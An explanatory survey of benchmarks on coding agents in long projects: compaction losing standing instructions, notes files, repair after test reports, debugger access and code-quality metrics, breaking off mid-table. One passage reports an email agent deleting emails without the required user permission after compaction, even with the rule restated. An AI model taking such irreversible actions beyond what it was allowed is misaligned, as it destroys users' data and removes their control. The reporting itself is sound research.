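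Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. This difference matters more than the average, because an agent can rediscover a feature missing from the summary by reading the code. After compaction, an agent working on `spend` would probably still know about `report` but might well not know about the confirmation rule.

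Two other studies found heavier losses under harsher conditions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted a single standing instruction into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, many of them stitched together from unrelated exchanges. The summaries, mostly by small open models, retained 17% of these instructions on average. No compaction method retained more than 28.6% of 126 naturally occurring constraints from GitHub issues.

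In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) used Sonnet 4.6 to run Claude Code's compaction prompt on 20 real agent configurations. After one round, 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10%. But each round halved the text, so the last summary had only about 3% of the original length available. An editor that inserts its rules file into every request would not depend on the summary for those rules.

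An agent may start breaking a rule when compaction drops that rule from its context. Wang and colleagues told an email agent to suggest deletions but wait for the user's permission before deleting anything. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 afterwards. Restating the rule reduced this to 13, so an agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its context.

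One remedy is to store standing instructions separately and append them to each summary. When Wang and colleagues did this, over 90% of the instructions survived. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) keeps shortened excerpts of recent work instead of a summary and never compacts an earlier compaction. In Claude Code, GLM 5.3 Flash solved 76.7% of Terminal-Bench tasks with this method and 71.0% with the built-in summaries at the same context budget. The method always keeps the user's first message in full, which suits a benchmark that gives all its instructions at the start. In a chain of requests, however, a rule from the third message could disappear after two compactions. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains the model itself to decide when to compact and what to preserve.

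Storing everything does not seem to be enough. Salle and colleagues saved the complete old conversation to a file and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve any model's scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.24 instead of 0.38 on the research papers.

### Notes and instruction files

Written notes can hold rules that the code doesn't show, but their measured benefits have been small. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written files of such notes. The success rate was 2.4% higher on average with these files, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files written by a language model slightly lowered the success rate and raised costs by 20% or more. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents and found no measurable effect on correctness.

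Neither result shows that notes are useless in a long project. Gloaguen and colleagues tested agents on single issues with complete descriptions, so there were no earlier requests for the files to record. The agents did follow the instructions in the files, which is what the confirmation rule in `spend` requires. Project overviews, however, did not help them.

Notes also go out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) compared outdated lines in instruction files with corrected ones in three cases. Agents followed an outdated command and an outdated procedure, but not an outdated file location, because they had already found the right file themselves. The agent cited the instruction file before its first mistaken action in only 2 of the 133 runs that went wrong, so a developer reading the log would seldom learn where the mistake came from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026)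 recommends maintaining such files as carefully as configuration, and its author acknowledges that one README had three inconsistent counts.

### EvoCode-Bench

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep satisfying a growing set of requirements. Its 26 tasks contain 227 requests, with 5 to 15 per task. Each task runs in one Docker container and one continuous session, so the agent's code, installed software and conversation carry over from one request to the next. The agent works through Terminus-2, a simple command-line harness, rather than an editor. The harness summarises long histories, so some details of the conversation may still be lost.

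The hidden tests are cumulative and check only the program's behaviour. A failed request ends the chain. Engineers wrote the requests, the tests and a reference solution for each step, and two reviewers checked whether a correct program built differently from the reference could pass.

In one 15-request task, the agent builds `dpipe`, a tool that transforms data files and must produce identical output every time. The fifth request changes how the tool computes and stores checksums, short codes used to detect changes in a file. The seventh corrects how it records where data came from, and the twelfth corrects a default setting for rescaling numbers. The last request only changes one kind of checksum and adds a small transformation, but the final tests also cover the earlier corrections, so an agent can fail the fifteenth request by undoing the correction made in the seventh.

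Thirteen agents attempted each task four times. Let r(t,a,i) be 1 if attempt a at task t passes all the tests after request i, and 0 if it fails or never gets that far. With N(t) requests in task t, the main score is

MT@4 = (1/26) × Σₜ (1/N(t)) × Σᵢ maxₐ r(t,a,i).

A request earns credit if at least one of the four attempts reaches and passes it. If the attempts at a five-request task pass 1, 3, 0 and 2 requests, the task scores 3/5.

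For the other score, SR, the harness first applies the reference solutions to all earlier requests. The agent then attempts the next request once, starting from that correct code. If s(t,i) is 1 for a success, then

SR = (1/227) × Σₜ Σᵢ s(t,i).

These are some of the results:

| Agent | MT@4 | SR | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 38.5% |
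| Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.7 | 46.7 | 11.5% |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 1.9 | 23.8 | 0% |

Newer models have replaced these, so the scores no longer show what the best agents can do, but comparing the two columns is still instructive.

### What the gap between the scores measures

As in ChainSWE, the comparison keeps the model, request and tests the same, but the agent continues from either its own history or correct reference code. In the tenth request for `dpipe`, the agent has to rename a field that holds a checksum. Under SR, it starts from reference code in which the checksums already work. Under MT@4, it must have made the earlier checksum change itself without breaking anything else. If the agent succeeds under SR but fails under MT@4, its own history probably caused the failure.

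Part of the gap between the two scores comes from how they are calculated. SR tests every request, whereas fail-stop scoring gives zero for everything after the first failure. Suppose an agent had a 76.7% chance of completing each request, no matter who wrote the earlier code. On a nine-request task, which is about the average length, its fail-stop score would average 33% for a single attempt and 69% for the best of four independent attempts. Opus 4.7's fail-stop score of 54.0 lies between these values, so its gap of 22.7 points could arise even if its own code were as good a starting point as the reference code.

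As further evidence that the agents' own code is to blame, Shen and colleagues report that agents could solve 57.0% of the failed requests when starting from the reference code. This share rises from 15.0% at the first request to more than 80% beyond the twelfth. But the number of failures counted grows from 886 at the first request to 2,931 at the seventh, even though fewer and fewer chains were still running, so the count must include requests that the agents never reached. For those requests, the calculation only repeats the SR result and provides no evidence about the agent's own code.

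SR stays between 52% and 57% from the third request to the eighth, so later requests are not much harder in themselves. Opus 4.6 has a higher SR than Opus 4.7 but scores ten points lower on MT@4. Compounding alone would not reverse their order, which suggests that maintaining one's own project is partly separate from the ability SR measures. However, there are only 26 tasks, so two or three of them can account for the ten-point gap. A cleaner test would rerun the same agent on the request where each chain first failed, starting from the reference code.

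The average MT@4 pass rate falls from 46.7% at the first request to 21.3% at the fifth, with all 26 tasks still included. Of the 338 combinations of an agent and a task, 158 passed the first request, and 123, 91, 77 and 72 were still passing after each of the next four. Of the 266 that had failed by the end, 180 failed at the first request, before the agent had any history to lose track of. The losses also slow down, with only 5 of the 77 remaining combinations failing at the fifth request. Those remaining are mostly strong agents on easier tasks, so the slowdown doesn't mean that a given agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes.

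Consistency also fell. Of the combinations in which at least one attempt passed the first request, 67% passed it in all four attempts. By the fifth request, this share was 20%. MT@4 therefore overstates what a developer gets from one attempt, as pass@5 does in IDE-Bench.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) measures persistence more directly by rechecking working requirements at later stages. Agents implemented newly requested behaviour on their first response in 77.3% of cases, but 11.4% of requirements that had already worked failed a later check.

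### How weak and strong agents fail

Shen and colleagues had a language model label the cause of each failed request in EvoCode-Bench from the test logs, then reviewed the labels themselves. They divided the agents into three tiers by MT@4. In every tier, 87% to 90% of failures were missed requirements, meaning the program lacked behaviour the user had asked for.

The tiers differ more in when they fail. Among the weakest agents, 57.4% of failed attempts ended in the first fifth of the requests, compared with 14.4% among the strongest. The strongest agents got far enough to damage working code, and regressions made up 35% of their failures at the second request (about six of 17). Agents in the middle tier more often left obsolete behaviour in place, which accounted for 23% of their failures at the fifth request (about five of 22). These counts illustrate a pattern but are too small to establish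 it. Weak agents might make the same mistakes if they got that far.

Missed requirements are the most common failure label, even among the strongest agents. This does not support the claim in *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, a popular account of the benchmark, that regressions are the real bottleneck. However, missed requirements and regressions may overlap, because a missed requirement can be an old one that still applies.

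### Requirements kept in project documents

In four of the 26 tasks, the requirements are in a specification or an `AGENTS.md` file. A request may contain only a notice that the document has changed, so the agent has to open it to find out how. Agents averaged 50.1 MT@4 on these tasks, compared with 20.9 on tasks with brief follow-up requests and 20.7 on tasks with the requirements written out in every request.

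A document could plausibly help because it states the current rules in one place, so the agent does not have to reconstruct them from a series of amendments. But Shen and colleagues say that four tasks are too few for a causal conclusion. Opus 4.6 scored 100 on them, and without them its overall score would fall from 44.0 to about 34. The four tasks are also shorter, averaging fewer than eight requests each compared with almost ten for the tasks with detailed requests, and fail-stop scoring favours short chains.

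*Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* claims that agents that tracked requirements in a document more than doubled their success rate. The benchmark supplied those documents, so it did not test whether agents keep good notes of their own. It also compared different tasks. Running the same chain once with a specification file and once with the same information in the requests would show whether the document itself makes the difference.

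### When a later request overturns an earlier one

Agents must remember earlier instructions and recognise which ones no longer apply. One EvoCode-Bench task asks for `buildctl`, a tool that runs the steps needed to build a program. The first request requires independent steps to continue if one step fails. The fifth changes the default so that, after a failure, the tool starts no further steps and marks those it never started as `cancelled`. A new option, `--keep-going`, restores the old behaviour. The hidden tests change to match, and everything from the other requests must still work.

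The benchmark labels each request as an extension, a correction, a conflict or a mixture of these. A conflict overturns a basic assumption, as in `buildctl`. Among the first three requests, agents passed 43.2% of extensions, 31.9% of corrections and 25.0% of conflicts, so a user's change of mind seems to make early requests harder. Among the next three, the pass rate was about 24% for all three types. Most failures on conflict requests (72.3%) were still missed requirements, and only 14.9% came from agents following the old rule.

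*GitHarness* (2026) similarly distinguishes between feedback that adds detail, feedback that adds a new dimension to the task, and feedback that revises or withdraws a requirement. Only the last kind invalidates existing work, and the agent must then decide which parts to keep.

An agent may fail to follow the current requirements because it misunderstands which ones apply, or because it understands them but edits the code badly. *Take It From Here* (2026), a test of taking over an existing project, can distinguish these two failures. In one phase, the agent gets the message history but no code. It must reconstruct the requirements in force just before the current request, including any overrides and removals, and cite the messages that support them. It must also decide whether it knows enough to act or should ask the user. In another setting, it also receives the code and makes the change.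 An agent that lists the right requirements for `buildctl` but leaves the old default in place has an editing problem that better memory would not solve.

### StateHarness

If agents lose track of a project because the information is scattered, a harness could make them keep an explicit record. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou et al., 2026) adds such a record to Claude Code without retraining the model. The agent writes down its current problem and working theory, a log of findings and decisions, the connections it has found between files, and the procedures that have repeatedly failed. The harness builds a short working brief from these notes and updates it by fixed rules instead of having a model write a summary.

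The harness also intervenes in the work. After three edits, it reminds the agent to update the record. Before the agent changes a function's interface or deletes a file, the harness searches for code, tests and documentation that the change might affect. If the agent keeps rereading the same file, a separate session may search the full log for something the agent overlooked. Before finishing, the agent has to review the original request and any unresolved warnings.

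Zou and colleagues compared this system with ordinary Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5 for both. They tested both on the code-reorganisation benchmark RefactorBench, five long terminal tasks and 37 chains of bugs from ChainSWE.

| Evaluation | Measure | Claude Code | StateHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench | Chains completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench | Follow-up checks passed | 87.0% | 95.4% |
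| Long terminal tasks | Mean reward | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE | Bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE | Regressions | 16 | 23 |
| ChainSWE | Remaining inconsistencies | 60 | 43 |

The improvement in follow-up checks best fits the purpose of the record. These checks cover updates to imports, calls and documentation that agents easily forget after the main change. The gain in completed chains is less certain because the two percentages correspond to five and six chains out of 17, a difference of only one chain.

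On ChainSWE, StateHarness caused 44% more regressions but fixed only about an eighth more bugs, so the additional repairs alone do not explain the increase, though a few bad patches could. In one example, ordinary Claude Code fixed a bug in a database tool, ran only the tests for that bug and broke ten other tests. StateHarness first made a similarly broad change, but then reran related tests, found a failure and narrowed the repair. The example shows how StateHarness can prevent regressions, although it produced more of them overall. It also suggests that some of the benefit comes from the instruction to run more tests rather than from the record, but the experiment tested the whole system at once and cannot separate the two effects.

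Zou and colleagues also did not use ChainSWE to test whether a later session could continue from the written record, which is where such a record should help most. They put all the bugs of a chain into one request, and the agent worked through them in one session. The extra work also raised the average time on ChainSWE from 300 to 383 seconds. A more elaborate harness with separate manager, worker and auditor roles took 2,214 seconds, fixed fewer bugs and caused 47 regressions.

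An agent that keeps an accurate record may still not act on it. In one terminal task, the agent noted that its tests covered 85.9% of the program's branches, short of the 90% the user had asked for, and continued until it reached 98.6%. In another, it recorded that its data-compression results missed their targets and that further adjustment might be needed, but then stopped.

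## Recovering from bugs when a check reports them

An agent that is told about a user's complaint or a failed hidden test no longer has to judge for itself whether its work is finished, but it still has to use the report to make a lasting repair. How often it succeeds depends heavily on what the report contains, which program it concerns and how the researchers count successes.

### The steps of a repair

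For example, the `spend` bug drops the last day of each month from `report`, so the lunch on 31 October is missing. Once the user complains, the agent has to reproduce the failure, find its cause, change the code, and confirm that the change fixed the bug and broke nothing else.

When a check reports a bug, the agent doesn't have to notice it unaided, which makes a large difference. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) contains 200 real bugs from open-source web applications, each of which appears only after a particular series of user actions. All five agents tested passed about 96% of the tasks when they received a detailed description of the bug, which they normally have to find themselves. But an agent can also misread a report. For example, if it wrongly takes a complaint about lunch to mean that the lunch category is broken, it will search the wrong code.

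Before editing anything, the agent should reproduce the bug by recording an expense on 31 October, running `spend report 2026-10` and seeing the wrong total. This step appears in a log as a command whose output shows the reported fault, but agents often test something else. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, which introduces the FeatureLoop benchmark, examined 263 failed runs. In 75.3% of them, the agent either didn't check the relevant user action or tested a helper or stand-in instead. One agent tested an internal merge routine while the running service still used the old code.

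In the log, an agent searching for the cause might read the function that selects a month's entries, then print the dates the function compares. An agent that skips this step may add a special case for 31 October, which satisfies the user but leaves 30 November broken. The log is weaker evidence here, though, because a model can sometimes find the cause just by reading the code.

A good repair may take only one edit, but in a bad one the agent often edits the same lines repeatedly without getting new information in between, which IDE-Bench would count as thrashing. After the repair, the agent should rerun the October report, then try November, `list` and `clear`. Many agents stop once the reported symptom is gone. In FeatureLoop, agents repaired 91 of 455 failed requirements after a report, but in 19 of those 91 cases another requirement the user had already stated was still unmet.

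Commercial editors now prescribe some of these steps. In Cursor's *Debug Mode*, the agent proposes several possible causes and adds logging, the user reproduces the bug, and the agent reads the logs before making a small fix. Because the user reproduces the bug, a successful session doesn't show that the agent could have fixed it alone. Visual Studio's Debugger Agent can do more of the process itself. According to Microsoft (2026), it finds or writes a focused test, uses the test to investigate the bug, and reruns it after the fix.

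### StaminaBench

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many requests an agent can complete before it leaves a bug it can't repair. In each test, the agent follows a written specification to build a web server that stores records, such as batches of coffee and customers' subscriptions. It then receives up to 100 requests, each combining five changes (six, according to an appendix). One request was to add a grind preference to subscriptions, rename the field for a batch's weight, allow longer country names, add a date for the last shipment, and provide a count of all batches.

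A program generates the tests from the current specification without using a language model. It checks the server only by sending it web requests. The suite grows from 20 or 30 tests to more than 100 by the twentieth or thirtieth request, and the code can reach 6,000 lines. The loop works as follows:

1. The benchmark chooses the next changes and updates its own copy of the specification.
2. The agent reads a description of the changes and edits its server.
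3. The benchmark starts the server and runs the hidden tests for the whole current specification.
4. If a test fails and retries remain, the agent receives a report and edits the code, and the benchmark runs the tests again.
5. If all tests pass, the agent gets the next request. If the last retry fails, the chain ends.

The score is the number of requests passed, including the original build, so the maximum is 101. Sobal and colleagues ran 26 combinations of seven open-weight models and six harnesses on the same 20 chains, which they call scenarios. The harnesses work from the command line rather than in an editor. They tested no closed frontier models because testing one combination would have cost an estimated $13,600 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or $22,700 with GPT-5.5. The results describe open models from the first half of 2026, and frontier models in Cursor or Devin Desktop may do much better.

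Without feedback, even the best combination, GLM-5 in the harness Mini-SWE, completed an average of only 6.2 requests before failing. Four of the seven models averaged no more than 1.4 in any harness, so they often failed on the original build or the first change. One failed test among a hundred is enough to end the chain of requests. Many failures came from not following details of the instructions. For example, a server filled in a default value when it received an explicitly empty one, although the instructions required an error. The agents could have looked this up, since the instructions remained in the workspace throughout.

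### How much detail the agent needs

With detailed reports and up to two retries per request, all 26 combinations lasted significantly longer, by up to about 12 times. Sobal and colleagues also varied the detail. A detailed report quotes the web request that the test sent, the server's answer and the answer it should have given. A medium report lists only the names of the failed tests, and a minimal one states that there is at least one problem somewhere. These are the results for GLM-5 in the harness OpenCode:

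| Feedback | Retries | Average requests passed | Implied success per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Minimal | 2 | 10.7 | 91% |
| Detailed | 2 | 57.0 | 99% |

The last column roughly converts average chain length into a success rate per request. If every request had the same chance p of success, retries included, the average length would be p + p² + … + p¹⁰¹, and solving for p gives the percentages. The chance varies between requests in real chains, but the conversion shows how much a modest difference matters over a long chain, since a gain of 17 percentage points per request makes the average chain twelve times as long.

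By the same estimate, the failure rate per request falls from 18% to 9% if the agent learns only that something is wrong and can try again. With detailed reports, it falls to about 1%, which would mean that GLM-5 repaired over 90% of its failures within two retries. Detail mattered even more for Qwen3.5-122B, whose result dropped from 39.4 requests with detailed reports to 2.8 with minimal ones.

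However, a detailed report leaves the agent much less debugging to do. It includes the exact input that reproduces the bug, and a message that the server accepted an empty roast level nearly identifies the faulty line. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is unavailable in most settings. A score of 57 requests suggests what an agent could do with a thorough automatic test suite, but an agent told only that "the total looks wrong" would probably do worse.

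When Sobal and colleagues allowed ten retries, the stronger models improved over roughly the first five attempts and then levelled off. Some bugs remained after all 11 attempts. Devstral Small 2 was supposed to store an activity type as free text but added a rule allowing only four values. The failure report included the server's error message, which listed the four values, but the agent still didn't remove the rule. Another agent deleted its server file in order to rewrite it, then produced malformed commands until the chain ended.

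### Failures caused by the harness

The stronger models lasted up to six times as long in the best harness as in the worst. GLM-5 passed 57.0 requests in OpenCode but only 15.1 in Mini-SWE, although Mini-SWE had been slightly ahead without feedback. A harness that produces good first attempts may therefore be much less useful for repairs. Harnesses built by the model's own developer had no reliable advantage, and Alibaba's QwenCode did significantly worse than OpenCode with both Qwen models.

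Some of the gap has little to do with programming. OpenHands was the worst harness for six of the seven models. When an agent sends the same message four times in a row, OpenHands raises an error that stays in the session and makes every later request fail. In the runs with ten retries, this ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 chains. OpenCode stopped with an error whenever a model tried to use a tool during compaction, which ended eight of Nemotron Super's chains. Other agents shut themselves down when they tried to restart their server with an overly broad command.

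StaminaBench restarted crashed agents up to ten times without counting the restarts as retries, but many crashed again. A user would experience these crashes as the agent failing, though a software update could fix them without any improvement in the model. The sixfold gap therefore applies only to the versions tested.

### Giving the agent a debugger

If agents repair bugs better when they know what the running program did, a debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen line and shows its current values, might replace a detailed report. In *debug-gym*, Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025) gave agents Python's debugger, pdb, and tested them on 300 SWE-bench tasks, allowing up to 50 actions and ten edits per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 37.2% of the tasks without the debugger, 48.4% with it, and 52.1% when it became available only after the fifth edit. OpenAI's o1-preview rose from 10.7% to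 30.2% with the debugger, while GPT-4o fell from 19.1% to 17.2%, a difference within the variation between runs.

The log from one of the smaller tests shows a good investigation. A shopping cart program had a total of 10.225, which the test required it to round to 10.23. Claude used the debugger to evaluate `round(10.225, 2)` and compare the result with 10.23, then replaced the rounding method.

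The large gain on SWE-bench may not carry over to current coding agents. The agent without a debugger could view files, edit them and run the tests, but couldn't run other commands. A modern agent with a terminal can already inspect a program by running small pieces of it. The agents in debug-gym could also read the tests, which makes the setting easier than one with hidden tests.

Newer results suggest that the debugger itself adds little. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) tested how accurately agents could locate faults. When the debugger was optional, agents used it in only 0.2% to 6.2% of attempts and otherwise ran the program or read the code. Access to the debugger raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for Luna 6 and 1.3 for Qwen 3.8. Encouraging agents to use it added at most another 0.6 points. The experiment did not test whether agents could repair the faults.

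How an agent is given a debugger may also matter. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) describes a system called Debug2Fix, in which giving the main agent a debugger didn't help, but having a specialised second agent operate it did. In another project, SWE-PDB, models seldom used the debugger's inspection commands before training, which improved both their use of the debugger and their results.

### Repairs in existing projects

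FeatureLoop tests repairs under harder conditions than StaminaBench. Its 61 tasks involve adding features to real projects, and 12 recent models attempted them in Claude Code. When a stage fails its cumulative tests, the agent receives a report and can make up to two corrections. The chain of stages then continues even if the bug remains.

Agents repaired only 113 of 733 failed stages, or 15.4%. The first correction accounted for 95 of these repairs and the second for 18. These are the results for six of the models:

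| Model | Tasks completed | Failed stages repaired | Working requirements preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.1% | 7 of 58 (12.1%) | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.5% | 4 of 47 (8.5%) | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.5% | 14 of 57 (24.6%) | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70.5% | 7 of 58 (12.1%) | 98.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 63.9% | 18 of 73 (24.7%) | 71.7% |
| Hy3 | 36.1% | 12 of 92 (13.0%) | 81.8% |

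The overall rate is far below the estimate of nine in ten for GLM-5 in StaminaBench, but the two aren't directly comparable because a FeatureLoop report may not mention every failure, yet a stage counts as repaired only if it meets all requirements so far. The nine TypeScript tasks, which are difficult, also lower the overall rate. They account for 354 of the 733 failed stages, and agents repaired only 14 of those 354. Without these tasks, the repair rate would be 26%.

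A single bug can also count as several failures. In NextChat, a chat application, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage after a report, then introduced a crash in the second. The agent kept adding features, but the crash remained through the last four stages. This one bug therefore accounted for five failed stages.

The repair rates also don't rank the models by skill. GPT-6 Astra failed 17 tasks, nine of which no model completed, so many of its failures were unusually hard to repair. Hy3 failed 39 tasks, most of which at least one other model completed. Hy3's slightly higher repair rate may only mean that it made more mistakes that were easy to fix.

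Comparing whole runs with and without reports avoids this problem, but chance differences between runs also affect the results. Agents completed 51.6% of tasks without reports and 64.1% with them. In 119 cases, a model completed a task only in the run with reports, but in 57 of these it received none, so chance must explain some of the individual successes. Chance also favored some runs without reports, since models completed 28 tasks only in those runs.

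### Starting from another agent's failure

A fairer comparison would give every agent the same failures to repair. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes such a test. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, had the weak model gpt-4o-mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the runs that failed. Other models then took over the machine as gpt-4o-mini had left it.

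The models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks and 11.2% in recovery. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on the original tasks with 34.8% but third in recovery, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2% on the original tasks but ranked first in recovery. The conference abstract *Recovery-Bench* concludes that recovery is a separate ability that needs its own measure.

The size of the drop is less certain, because the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed are probably harder than average. Suppose the 26.3% covers all tasks, and gpt-4o-mini solved a tenth of them, which every other model could solve too. The models would then average about 18% on the remaining tasks, even from a clean start, so some of the fall to 11.2% could come from the choice of tasks. *SWE-Residual* avoids this problem by giving an agent the same request twice, once with clean code and once with the leftovers.

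Letta also varied how much the new agent knew about the failed attempt. Agents did best when they received only the machine, worse with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full history. A record of mistakes can apparently mislead an agent more than it helps. The models tested are from 2025, so newer ones may handle such a history better. A more recent framework, *ContinuityBench*, interrupts a run at chosen points and resumes it with one of three levels of information about the earlier work, the lowest being none. It measures how well an agent continues unfinished work, which may or may not contain a bug.

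Repairing another agent's failure differs from repairing one's own. The agent that wrote `report` an hour ago still has the conversation in which it chose how to compare dates, unless compaction has removed it. That history can lead it to the faulty line, or it can make the agent keep relying on the wrong assumption that caused the bug. An agent that inherits the code has neither the history nor the assumption, so it must first work out what the code is supposed to do. It may also inherit many faults at once, including damaged settings or missing files, whereas a bug made in the current session may be a single mistake in a program that otherwise works. A strong model may also easily spot errors typical of gpt-4o-mini but overlook the kind it makes itself.

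A direct test would save the workspace when an agent's own work fails a check, then give the saved workspace and the same failure report to the agent in its existing session, the same model in a new session, and a different model in a new session. Comparing the first two would show whether the earlier conversation helps, and comparing the last two would show whether another model is better at finding the mistake.

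### Measuring recovery

Fail-stop scoring, which Shen and colleagues use in EvoCode-Bench, cannot measure recovery, because the chain ends before the agent could make a later repair. StaminaBench allows repairs within a request, but its score doesn't distinguish an agent that gets 50 requests right on the first try from one that needs two retries for each. It also ends the chain at the first bug that survives the retries. *EvoWeb* (2026) uses an adjustable score with fail-stop and independent scoring as its two extremes. This softens the penalty for an early failure, but the score measures delivered functionality, so it still doesn't show which bugs the agent repaired.

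A better measure follows each bug from the request that introduced it to the request in which it disappeared. Suppose a chain of ten requests for `spend` produced these four:

| Bug | Introduced | Repaired | Requests survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| `report` omits the last day of the month | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| `import` rejects refunds | 3 | 3, after a failed test | 0 |
| `list` puts entries in the wrong order | 5 | never | at least 5 |
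| `clear` leaves one entry behind | 9 | never | at least 1 |

The agent repaired two of the four bugs, or 50%. But it had only one more request in which to repair `clear`, so counting that bug in full is unfair. For a chain of N requests, evaluators can instead calculate

R(k) = (bugs repaired within k requests) / (all bugs introduced by request N − k),

counting only bugs from the denominator in the numerator. Here R(0) is 1/4, because the agent repaired one of the four bugs before the next request. R(2) is 2/3, since the bug in `clear` appeared too late to count. Reporting R for several values of k shows both how many bugs the agent repairs and how long the user has to live with them.

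To calculate this, researchers have to continue the chain after failures, save the workspace after every request and run all applicable tests on each saved version. They also have to group tests that fail for the same reason, or the crash in NextChat would again count as several bugs. If a user withdraws a feature, researchers should remove its bugs from the count without recording them as repairs.

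Recovery rates also depend on what counts as a bug. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* reports that agents recovered from 95.0% of errors in the tasks they passed. These errors include mistyped commands and failed network connections, which the agent usually sees at once and which may never affect the finished program. Passed and failed tasks had similar numbers of errors, 2.09 and 2.71 on average, and Snorkel AI concludes from this that recovery matters more than avoiding errors. This reasoning is partly circular, because an agent that never recovers from a serious error will usually fail the task.

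Evaluations should also count repairs that follow a check's report separately from those an agent makes unprompted, and should state with the result how detailed the report was. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* runs all 20 requests of a chain even when something fails, which makes it possible to observe unprompted repairs.

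## Reusing and refactoring helper code

Hidden tests give the same result whether an agent reuses a helper or writes a second copy of it, so measuring reuse requires inspecting the code after every request. *SlopCodeBench* does this for agents that build and extend their own programs.

### How SlopCodeBench works

The May 2026 version has 36 problems with 196 requests, three to eight per problem. The researchers wrote the problems by hand, including a password manager, a spreadsheet grader and a planner for factories in the video game EVE Online. The agent starts from an empty folder, writes the program, and then extends its own code at each request. The requests describe only what the program should do when somebody runs it or sends it a web request, so the agent makes every decision about the code's structure. The researchers discarded problems that agents could solve in one go or that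 did not depend on such decisions.

Each request opens a new session in a fresh Docker container, and only the project's folder carries over. The agent therefore has no memory of the helpers it wrote earlier and can reuse one only by finding it in the code. Most models ran in their developer's own command-line tool, such as Claude Code or Codex, and all of them wrote Python. The hidden tests are cumulative, and the agent never sees their results.

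One problem, a tool for searching source code, shows how an early choice can become expensive. Its five requests are:

1. Search Python files for an exact text or a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters.
2. Support JavaScript and C++ as well.
3. Search by the structure of the code.
4. Select pieces of code with more detailed rules, and fix them automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

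Nothing in the first request indicates that other languages will follow, and its rules file may list only Python. The quickest solution is to write the check for Python files directly into the search loop, and it passes. At the second request, the agent has to find every place where the code is specific to Python. If it had kept all language-specific details in one table, it would only need to add two rows.

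The third request is harder to add to a hasty design. A pattern such as `$X == $X` must find any comparison of an expression, of any length, with itself. A regular expression cannot reliably tell where an expression ends because it treats code as a string of characters, so the tool now needs a parser, which turns code into a tree of nested parts. An agent can restructure its search to accommodate both methods or add the new one beside the old. The fifth request then requires support for three more languages, whichever design the agent chose. One solution ended with a 117-line function, `find_matches_in_file`, that handled every kind of rule inside a single loop.

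### Erosion and verbosity

The benchmark has two scores for code quality, and neither depends on whether the program works. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions such as `if`. Each function f gets a mass that also takes account of its length in lines of source code (SLOC):

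mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f).

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

Erosion = (sum of mass(f) over functions with CC(f) > 10) / (sum of mass(f) over all functions).

Suppose a program has three functions with complexities of 15, 4 and 3 and lengths of 100, 25 and 16 lines. Their masses are 15 × 10 = 150, 4 × 5 = 20 and 3 × 4 = 12. Only the first function exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 150/182, or 0.82.

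If the agent splits that function into three pieces with a complexity of 6 each, no function's complexity exceeds 10 and erosion falls to zero, even if each piece has only one caller. Shorter functions may well be easier to read, but the score measures how concentrated the complexity is, not how much code is reused. Copying code can even improve the score. If the agent leaves the long function alone and pastes five more copies of the 25-line function into the program, the total mass rises to 282 and erosion drops from 0.82 to 0.53.

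Verbosity is there to catch such copies:

Verbosity = (lines that match a rule for wasteful code or duplicate other code) / (all lines).

The paper describes 137 rules for patterns such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. In the example, the five copies add 125 lines to the original 141, so at least 125 of the 266 lines are duplicates and verbosity is at least 0.47.

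An agent can still fail to reuse a helper without affecting either score. If it writes a second `to_cents` that is short, tidy and structured differently from the first, it adds no complex function or structural duplicate, even though the program now converts amounts in two places.

A language model could look for such cases, as the grader in CursorBench presumably does. But in *If coding is solved, what now?*, Sebastian (2026) reports that AI judges are the most common way to assess code quality and that they rarely work. He was looking for a way to measure sloppy code for the software company Earendil, and he attributes the difficulty to the human taste such judgments require.

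### How the agents' code changed

The researchers tested 15 models, and none completed a single problem. These are some of the results:

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core tests only | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
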